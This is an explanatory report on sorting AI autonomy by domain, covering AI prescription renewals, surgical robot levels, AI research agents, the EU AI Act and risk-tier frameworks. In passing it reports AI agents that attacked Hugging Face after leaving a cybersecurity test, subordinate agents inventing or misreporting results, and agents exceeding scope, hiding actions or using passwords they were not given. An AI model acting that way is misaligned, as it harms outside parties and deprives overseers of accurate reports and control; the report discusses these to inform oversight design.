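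The monthly check will reveal a common fault sooner than a rare one. Suppose the app issues 400 prescriptions in a month and eight are wrong. A doctor who checks 40 at random has about a 43% chance of missing all eight. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be much harder to accept for blood thinners.

### Who answers for a mistake

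The AMA's levels specify what the doctor does but not who pays if the patient is harmed. Utah's pilots deal with that separately. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as it keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. An injured patient might therefore have an insurer to claim from, while the state gives up one of its usual ways of disciplining a bad prescriber.

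Nolla's prescriptions carry a clinician's name, though no person writes them. The name makes it look as though someone judged the case, which will usually be untrue in the later stages. Britain's rules for automated cars avoid this confusion by treating the person in the seat as the driver only when she has to monitor the car or has taken over.

### Robots in the operating theatre

In surgery the usual scale is about planning and acting. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed it in 2017, with six levels that resemble those for cars:

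| Level | Name | Who plans and who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon does both |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon stays in continuous control while the robot helps |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The surgeon chooses a task, such as a set movement, and the robot performs it |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot produces a plan, the surgeon approves it and the robot carries it out |
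| 4 | High autonomy | The robot plans, acts and changes the plan as needed while a surgeon oversees it |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot operates without a surgeon |

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched nearly 38,000 regulatory records from 2015 to 2023 and found 49 surgical robots. They rated them on a similar scale that starts at Level 1. Forty-two robots (86%) were at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2 and three (6%) at Level 3, with none above that. The Level 3 robots mill bone for joint replacements, take samples from the prostate and harvest hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 robots had accompanying clinical test data, including all three at Level 3.

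The best-known surgical robot, da Vinci, is at Level 1 because the surgeon controls every movement. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (2026) instead puts most commercial systems at Level 0. The difference in classification matters little in practice because the surgeon is operating either way.

A disagreement about bone milling matters more. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) places it at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the robot removes tissue by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. Lee and colleagues place it at Level 3. Their rating fits the scale better, because a Level 4 robot can revise the plan, and these machines follow a programmed sequence. According to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a review that uses Yang's levels, no specific examples of Level 4 exist yet. A hospital that saw the Level 4 rating in *Surgery 4.0* and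 assumed the robot could revise the plan would expect it to handle surprises that it cannot.

The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", reasoning that surgeons directly control all the systems it has cleared. Lee and colleagues consider this out of date, since some robots now mill bone while the surgeon watches. They add that autonomy levels alone cannot measure risk, which depends on the procedure. A Level 3 robot that harvests hair follicles can do far less damage than a Level 1 robot operating near the heart.

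### Eight gallbladders

Research robots are more autonomous than the ones in hospitals. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Johns Hopkins University robot that did part of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the tubes that hold the organ in place. It succeeded without human help on all eight pig gallbladders it tried. The organs were new to the robot, and the researchers had already removed them from the animals.

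The work is difficult to automate because it consists of many steps, each of which depends on the ones before. A robot that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 20 in a row only about two times in three. The Johns Hopkins team therefore trained its robot to recover from mistakes, in a way that the project page for *SRT-H* describes:

1. People controlled the robot through about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some they deliberately put it in a bad position, for example by missing a grasp, and then showed it how to recover.
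2. During the operation, one neural network watches and produces two instructions in plain English. One is the next task, and the other is a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer.
3. The same network decides whether the robot needs the correction.
4. A second network receives whichever instruction applies and turns it into movements.

In one recorded case, the robot aimed a clip at both tubes, and the first network corrected it so that it clipped only one. In other cases, the robot overshot its target or failed to grasp the gallbladder, then tried again. A surgeon can also correct the robot by voice, which counts as an intervention, but the robot needed no interventions in the eight tests.

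Eight successes in eight trials is weaker evidence than "100%" suggests, because a robot that succeeded only 70% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of getting the same result. The gallbladders also weren't in a living patient, so there was no bleeding, breathing movement or risk of harm, although the robot coped when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood. Axel Krieger, who led the research, compared the robot to a self-driving car that can "navigate any road, in any condition", GDN Online reports. A car that could do that would be Level 5, but the experiment is closer to a successful test on a closed track.

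Kim and colleagues claim only "step-level autonomy", which is hard to place on Yang's scale. The robot resembled Level 4 in adjusting its actions without approval, but it resembled Level 2 in performing only part of a procedure that people had chosen.

### How much of the research AI leads

AI companies use similar language about their own work, but they grade autonomy by who directs a project rather than who interprets a result. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported results from its R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models carry out. At the level Anthropic calls AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

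Claude can lead a project while people supervise it loosely or closely. One supervisor might read a weekly summary, while another might redirect the project every afternoon. The percentage also doesn't measure how important the work was. If Claude led a hundred routine experiments but people chose the one idea that made them worthwhile, the percentage would greatly overstate how much credit Claude deserved.

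Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. Huang and colleagues found that many models tend to favour AI, so the ratings might overstate Claude's contribution. The rise from almost nothing to a quarter is probably too large for this bias alone to explain, but outside researchers could check by rating a sample of the same work.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the company's research priorities. The definition combines a task length, much like METR's time horizon, with a requirement that humans direct the work. OpenAI relied on its own measurements, and over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A system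 that needs help can still be useful as an intern, but it would not meet NIST's standard of completing a mission without help.

Some research tasks are easy to check from outside. The benchmark CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% success on it in 2024 to nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. But an independent test found the biggest weaknesses in deciding what is worth finding out, which reproducing a result doesn't require.

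### An independent test of AI researchers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

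One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for computing. The agents could delegate parts of the work to other agents, search the web, and request reviews from AI tools.

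The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first scored 2 and the second 1. One reviewer called the choices of experiment and method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers. Most of the researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Humans intervened during the runs only to repair a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

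The agents' first ideas were also good and resembled those of the original authors. But the agents abandoned these ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

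Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, these agents showed no significant sign of cheating to get a better score. They began with claims that would have been easier to publish and dropped them when the evidence didn't support them. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five.

The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues chose this design because anonymous conference reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. The core team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and the team acknowledges that this view could have influenced its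 interpretation. The agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft either, so prejudice against AI probably doesn't explain the rejections.

GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the second question in OpenAI's own software, did not do much better than the earlier agent. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It did find real data, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial examples. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. Newer models may do better.

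These rejections don't contradict Anthropic's 26% or OpenAI's intern. A supervisor who saw the first agent settle on a method after five hours could have told it to explore for longer, and the agent had the engineering skill to do so. The same system might therefore lead a project successfully under supervision but fail when left alone for six days. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Much of it may be improving a known score, which agents already do well.

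### Capability, permission and actual use

The schemes in these two fields mix capability and permission in different ways:

| Scheme | What it grades | Capability or permission |
|---|---|---|
| AMA classes | Who interprets the result, and who can stop an action | Mainly permission, with evidence of validity required |
| Surgical levels | Who plans and who acts | Capability for a prototype, both for a cleared robot |
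| Utah's stages | When a doctor checks a prescription | Permission |
| Anthropic's index | Who leads the work | Both, because it counts actual use |
| OpenAI's research intern | Length of task and who sets the direction | Capability under human direction |
| Kirgis and colleagues' test | Quality of the finished research | Capability |

Anthropic's index would fall to zero if the company forbade Claude to lead projects, even if the model were just as capable. The index can also rise without a better model if staff become more willing to delegate, as users of Claude Code did. Similarly, the count of cleared surgical robots depends on what companies have submitted and the FDA has allowed, so the absence of Level 4 robots is weak evidence about what engineers could build.

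Checking samples also works better for supervising prescriptions than for supervising research. Each prescription is a separate decision, so a doctor who checks one in ten learns something about the other nine. Decisions in a research project depend on earlier ones. Someone who checked a tenth of the agents' experiments might have found that all of them were run correctly, but missed that the agents had abandoned their best ideas on the first day.

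## The case for and against sorting autonomy by domain

Prescriptions and research need different kinds of checking, and such differences are the main reason to sort autonomy by domain. The argument runs as follows:

1. The supervision a system needs depends on how often it makes mistakes, what a mistake costs, how likely someone is to notice in time, whether anyone can undo the damage, and who is liable.
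2. These things differ between domains, even when the system is the same.
3. A general level of autonomy describes how a system and its user share the work, and leaves these things out.
4. A general level therefore doesn't say how much supervision a system needs, so each domain should have its own categories.

Suppose a language model makes a mistake in 20 of every 1,000 jobs, whatever the job. The number of mistakes that nobody corrects is then:

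*uncorrected mistakes = 20 × (1 − chance of noticing in time × chance of undoing it once noticed)*

With some invented but plausible chances, the results are:

| Use | Noticing in time | Undoing it | Uncorrected mistakes per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 95% | 98% | 1.4 |
| Sorting patients by urgency | 60% | 90% | 9.2 |
| Planning drone routes | 50% | 30% | 17 |

The model is equally accurate in all three uses, but leaves about twelve times as many uncorrected mistakes when it plans drone routes as when it writes code. The mistakes also differ in severity, since a broken web page is much less serious than an untreated stroke.

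However, mistakes within a single domain can differ greatly, as they do between code for a video game and code for a pacemaker. The argument therefore supports sorting systems by the severity, visibility and reversibility of their mistakes, and the domain is only a rough guide to these. Domains are still convenient because professional training, inspection and insurance already follow them. A hospital inspector, for example, knows how much harm a missed stroke does and how often tired staff miss one. But a category as broad as "medicine" would need subdivisions, just as a car's autonomy level needs to specify where and when it applies.

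### How much of the work people hand over

The domain leaves out the application level, which can vary separately:

| Application level | Software | Emergency department | Drone deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function | Completes a line of code | Picks out symptoms from a nurse's notes | Estimates the wind on a route |
| A whole task | Repairs one fault | Decides how urgent one patient is | Plans one flight |
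| A whole mission | Keeps a service running overnight | Manages the queue for a shift | Plans and replans an afternoon's flights |
| The choice of missions | Decides what software to build | Decides which patients to call in | Decides which deliveries to accept |

*What is an intelligent system?* describes an "abstraction gap" between what a user asks for and the actions that achieve it. The gap is small for a thermostat, which only has to compare two temperatures, and large for a car that has to turn "take me to the airport" into thousands of small movements. The gap usually widens further down the table, so the system makes more decisions that nobody sees individually.

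The supervisor's job changes too. If the system performs a single function, she can check its output directly. If it carries out a whole mission, she has to check whether the limits she set beforehand still make sense. If it chooses its own missions, she has to judge whether the goal was worth pursuing.

### One model in three jobs

Suppose three organisations use the same language model. A travel company uses it to repair booking software, a hospital to rank emergency patients by urgency, and a courier firm to plan drone flights that carry blood samples. Each gives the model one whole task at a time and lets it act while a person supervises and may step in. This is Level 4 on the five-level scale in *What is an intelligent system?* At Level 3, a person confirms every action, and at Level 5, the user only specifies the task.

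| | Repairing software | Ranking patients | Planning drone flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | One booking system with automatic tests | Adults at one hospital whom a nurse has already questioned | One route between two hospitals, in daylight and light wind |
| Application level | A whole task: one fault | A whole task: one patient | A whole task: one flight |
| Permission | Release any repair that passes the tests | Place the patient in the queue | Send the route to the drone |
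| Reversibility | An engineer restores the old version in minutes | A nurse moves the patient up, but can't undo harm from the wait | The drone can turn back, but nobody can undo a crash |
| Who takes over | An engineer, within an hour | A nurse, within minutes | A remote pilot, within seconds |

The travel company can do most of its checking afterwards. An engineer might read a sample of the repairs each morning, while other software restores the old version if errors increase.

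The hospital needs to check some decisions before they take effect. If the model ranks a sprained ankle as urgent, a doctor will see the mistake as soon as she examines the patient, and other patients will lose a little time. If it ranks a stroke as minor, the patient may sit in the waiting room until it is too late to treat her properly. A nurse should therefore confirm every low ranking, but a high one can take effect immediately.

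The courier firm's pilot has only seconds to react, so most of the checking has to happen before take-off. Separate software could test each route for height, restricted airspace and battery life. The pilot also needs a control that lands the drone safely, because switching it off would make it fall.

The nurse's confirmation moves the hospital's system down to Level 3 for low rankings, so a defender of general scales could correctly point out that the three systems aren't at the same level. But the hospital could only choose that level by considering which mistakes its staff would fail to notice. The scale doesn't help with that decision, though it can be used to record it.

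Raising the application level changes the supervision again. Suppose the hospital lets the model manage the queue for a whole shift. Each ranking may be reasonable, but a man with moderate stomach pain could keep moving back as more urgent patients arrive. A nurse who checks rankings one at a time could miss this. The hospital would need another rule, such as a maximum wait before someone re-examines a waiting patient.

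### When one job crosses several domains

A general-purpose agent may not stay in one domain. Suppose a hospital manager asks an agent to shorten the wait for blood test results. The agent rewrites the program that books couriers, changes the order in which the laboratory handles samples, and sends some of them by drone. This request involves software, medicine and aviation, though the manager mentioned none of them. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* that legal rules based on use work for systems confined to one domain but become harder to apply to AI that operates in several, with different risks in each.

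One reply is to apply the rules to each action instead of to the agent. The program that runs an agent's function calls could apply aviation rules to a drone route and clinical rules to a change in the laboratory's queue. But the domain isn't always clear from the call. Editing one cell of a spreadsheet looks like office work, even if the laboratory uses that spreadsheet to decide which samples to test first.

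The hospital could instead apply the strictest rules of any domain the agent can reach. This is safer, but an agent that mostly books couriers would then need as much supervision as one that treats patients. It is often better to limit what the agent can reach, for instance by giving it the courier program but not the laboratory's spreadsheet. A drawback of sorting by domain is that these limits give up some of the benefit of a general-purpose agent.

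### Too many schemes, and a choice among them

Cars, weapons and medical software have separate schemes that use the word "autonomous" differently. A company that works in ten domains might have to learn ten schemes, and each one gives it another chance to pick the least demanding category. A firm that sells software for ranking patients could describe it as a waiting-room display, and a weapons contractor has a similar reason to prefer the "semi-autonomous" label.

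A single scale doesn't prevent this, since a company can call its user an "approver" even if she approves everything without reading it. Regulators can reduce the problem by considering how people will foreseeably use a product, as well as how its maker describes it, when they classify it. A scheme could also use the same questions in every domain and allow different answers, as the profile of the three jobs does. Companies would still have to learn several sets of rules, but they could collect the same information for all of them.

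### Hazards that every domain shares

Some dangers have little to do with the domain. Whether an agent is writing code or ranking patients, it may exceed its authorised scope, hide what it did or use a password it was not meant to have. Sorting by domain also relies on systems staying where people put them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test, so even excellent rules for that test would have done little to protect an outside company unless they kept the agents inside the test environment.

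This is a good argument for minimum rules that apply everywhere, such as limited access, records that the agent can't alter and a reliable way to stop it. Inspecting an agent's code could help check whether it meets them. Cihon and colleagues score the code without considering which domain the agent is for, but they note that a system's impact depends partly on whether it is used for something critical, which the code of a general framework doesn't show.

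Even a minimum rule common to all domains needs details from each one. An engineer can stop a coding agent at any moment, but a drone has to land first, and a hospital that switches off its ranking software needs a nurse ready to take over the queue. The common rule can require a safe way to stop, with the specifics set out in each domain's own rules.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, combines domain categories with general rules. According to *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, an AI system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the Definition of an Artificial Intelligence System* (2025) explain that this means some independence from human involvement. Autonomy therefore helps to decide whether the Act covers a system at all, but the Act doesn't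 define any levels of it. Most duties depend instead on what people use a system for or what a model can do:

| What the Act covers | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Nobody may sell or use AI for them | 2 February 2025, with new bans on sexual images of people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data | 2 August 2025 |
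| General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| Chatbots and AI-generated content | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and mark the content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| High-risk uses | Manage risks, keep records, ensure accuracy and provide human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
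| High-risk AI in regulated products | The same | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the two dates for high-risk uses because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses.

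The Act would treat the three jobs differently. Repairing booking software is not on the high-risk list, so the model's developer would have the main duties. Ranking emergency patients is on the list, and if the hospital's software also counts as a medical device, its maker follows the assessment procedure for medical devices. Civil drones come mostly under aviation law, and the Act excludes military ones.

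Autonomy matters again once a use counts as high-risk, because the Act then requires human oversight to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. This is close to what the three jobs require, since the domain determines what could go wrong and the degree of autonomy helps determine what a supervisor has to do.

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, based on their capability. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations does so. These rules cover hazards that could spread through many domains at once, which a list of uses would handle badly.

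An organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can also take on the duties of its maker. This rule works less well for the agent that reached the laboratory's queue while trying to speed up blood tests than for cases where someone chose the new use. The 2026 amendment may help by letting one body see an agent's work in several domains. It makes the EU's AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, except where a sector's own authority stays in charge. The office can inspect premises and demand access to a system.

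### Gaps in the Act

The Act gives companies some influence over their systems' risk category. It defines a system's intended purpose by what the maker states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, a status that can make a product's AI high-risk. The maker decides whether preventing harm is one of the component's purposes, and software that only provides automation or convenience doesn't count. This exclusion avoids burdening harmless features, but it gives companies a reason to describe software as a convenience. The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a maker can't assume everyone will follow the instructions.

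If a private hospital's ranking software is already on the market before the high-risk duties begin, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. One hospital could therefore use software that meets the rules while another uses similar software that doesn't have to.

The Act's rules on capability may not cover research models, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research and development before putting them on the market. The exclusion may apply to the unreleased OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, although lawyers could dispute whether it covers models that a company later sells. Rules that apply only once a model is on the market come too late for hazards that appear during testing.

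The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only as an example in a catch-all code for emerging technologies. Organisations that want to assess high-risk systems use the code to state their expertise. The code doesn't create a risk category for agents.

### Levels borrowed from cars

Soder and colleagues would extend the British approach to automated cars to AI agents generally. Their brief, from the European think tank interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, proposes five levels. The levels depend on how broad the agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and how much of the outside world it can reach. As the user loses control, liability shifts towards the developer:

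- At **Levels 1 and 2**, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user is mostly liable.
- At **Levels 3 and 4**, responsibility begins to shift to the companies that built the agent.
- At **Level 5**, the agent decides and acts with little human involvement, and its developers bear more of the liability. Courts might even hold them strictly liable, which means liable however careful they were.

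The brief is inconsistent about Level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at Level 3, but a later passage groups Level 3 with Levels 1 and 2, where users are still in charge. Many disputes would probably arise at this level, because the user has handed over much of the work but can still intervene.

Soder and colleagues acknowledge that cars are a special case, because driving is a fairly bounded activity and the controls that matter, steering, accelerating and braking, are easy to identify. Britain also authorises a car before people may use it as self-driving, whereas nobody authorises AI agents in this way. Soder and colleagues ask what the equivalent controls would be for an agent, and whether Level 5 agents should need authorisation in high-risk settings.

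Shifting all liability to developers would also make users careless. A firm might choose the most autonomous agent available if it expected the developer to pay for any damage. The brief therefore argues that users should remain responsible for choosing an agent sensibly and overseeing it.

Its suggestion about insurance would transfer to other domains more easily than the levels would. An insurer would compensate the victim promptly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A patient or a travel company's customer could get paid before anyone worked out which of several companies caused the mistake.

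### Risk tiers

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* treats autonomy as one of twelve dimensions of risk. Reviewers score an agent from 1 to 3 on each dimension. The others include how many people the agent could harm, how sensitive its data is and whether anyone can reverse its actions. An agent goes in Tier 3, the highest, if it scores a 3 on any dimension or is at the top of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. A team of agents gets the same tier as its highest-tier member.

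The framework's illustrative scores show why autonomy levels aren't enough:

| Kind of agent | Autonomy level | Highest score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions from documents | L1–L2 | 2 | 2 |
| Supports clinical or financial decisions | L1–L2 | 3, for sensitive data | 3 |
| Buys and pays for things | L3 | 2 | 2 |
| Calls outside software | L3 | 3, for the systems it reaches and the ways data can leave | 3 |

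The framework places agents at the same level in different tiers, but reviewers could easily disagree about these placements. For example, it scores the purchasing agent only 1 for authority to act, a score meant for agents that read or advise. Its scoring guide assigns 3 to agents with full authority to carry out transactions, and that score would put the purchasing agent in Tier 3 as well.

According to the framework, average scores help separate low risk from medium, but under its stated rules they can't. An agent is in Tier 1 only if every score is 1, and any score of 2 moves it to Tier 2, whatever its average. The highest score therefore almost entirely determines the tier. This prevents eleven low scores from hiding one serious danger, but it also puts many agents in the top tier.

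All three jobs would probably be in Tier 3. The hospital's software handles regulated data, nobody can undo a drone crash, and coding agents with access to live systems are expected to fall in Tier 3 under the framework. Each organisation would learn from the tier that it should take great care, but the tier wouldn't show that the hospital should confirm low rankings or that the courier firm should check routes before take-off. The twelve scores contain more of the information they need than the tier does. Organisations also record the agent's industry, but the framework doesn't use it to calculate the tier.

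### What the word "agentic" hides

A product's label can keep people from asking these questions. CSIS warns that American military buyers may request "agentic capabilities" without specifying what the system should do. One supplier could then deliver a chatbot and another a system that starts operations by itself, and both would have met the request. Testers would also have difficulty, because no single test suits everything that companies sell as "agentic."

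CSIS wants suppliers to provide a capability sheet for each system, showing where it fits into an organisation's work, what it may start without approval and who is responsible when it acts. Systems with more autonomy and access to critical equipment would face harder tests. The sheet would give buyers much of the profile drawn up for the three jobs and make it harder for a supplier to sell the same product as a simple assistant to one buyer and an autonomous agent to another.

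CSIS also asks which human routines the system will disrupt, a question the other schemes mostly leave out. In its example, a planning assistant looks modest but reduces debate among military staff, until nobody is sure whether the officers or the software made a decision. The same could happen in the emergency department. A nurse who used to judge every patient herself might start by reading the model's ranking. After a year, she might be much worse at noticing a stroke it missed, even though the hospital's profile would still list her as the person who takes over.
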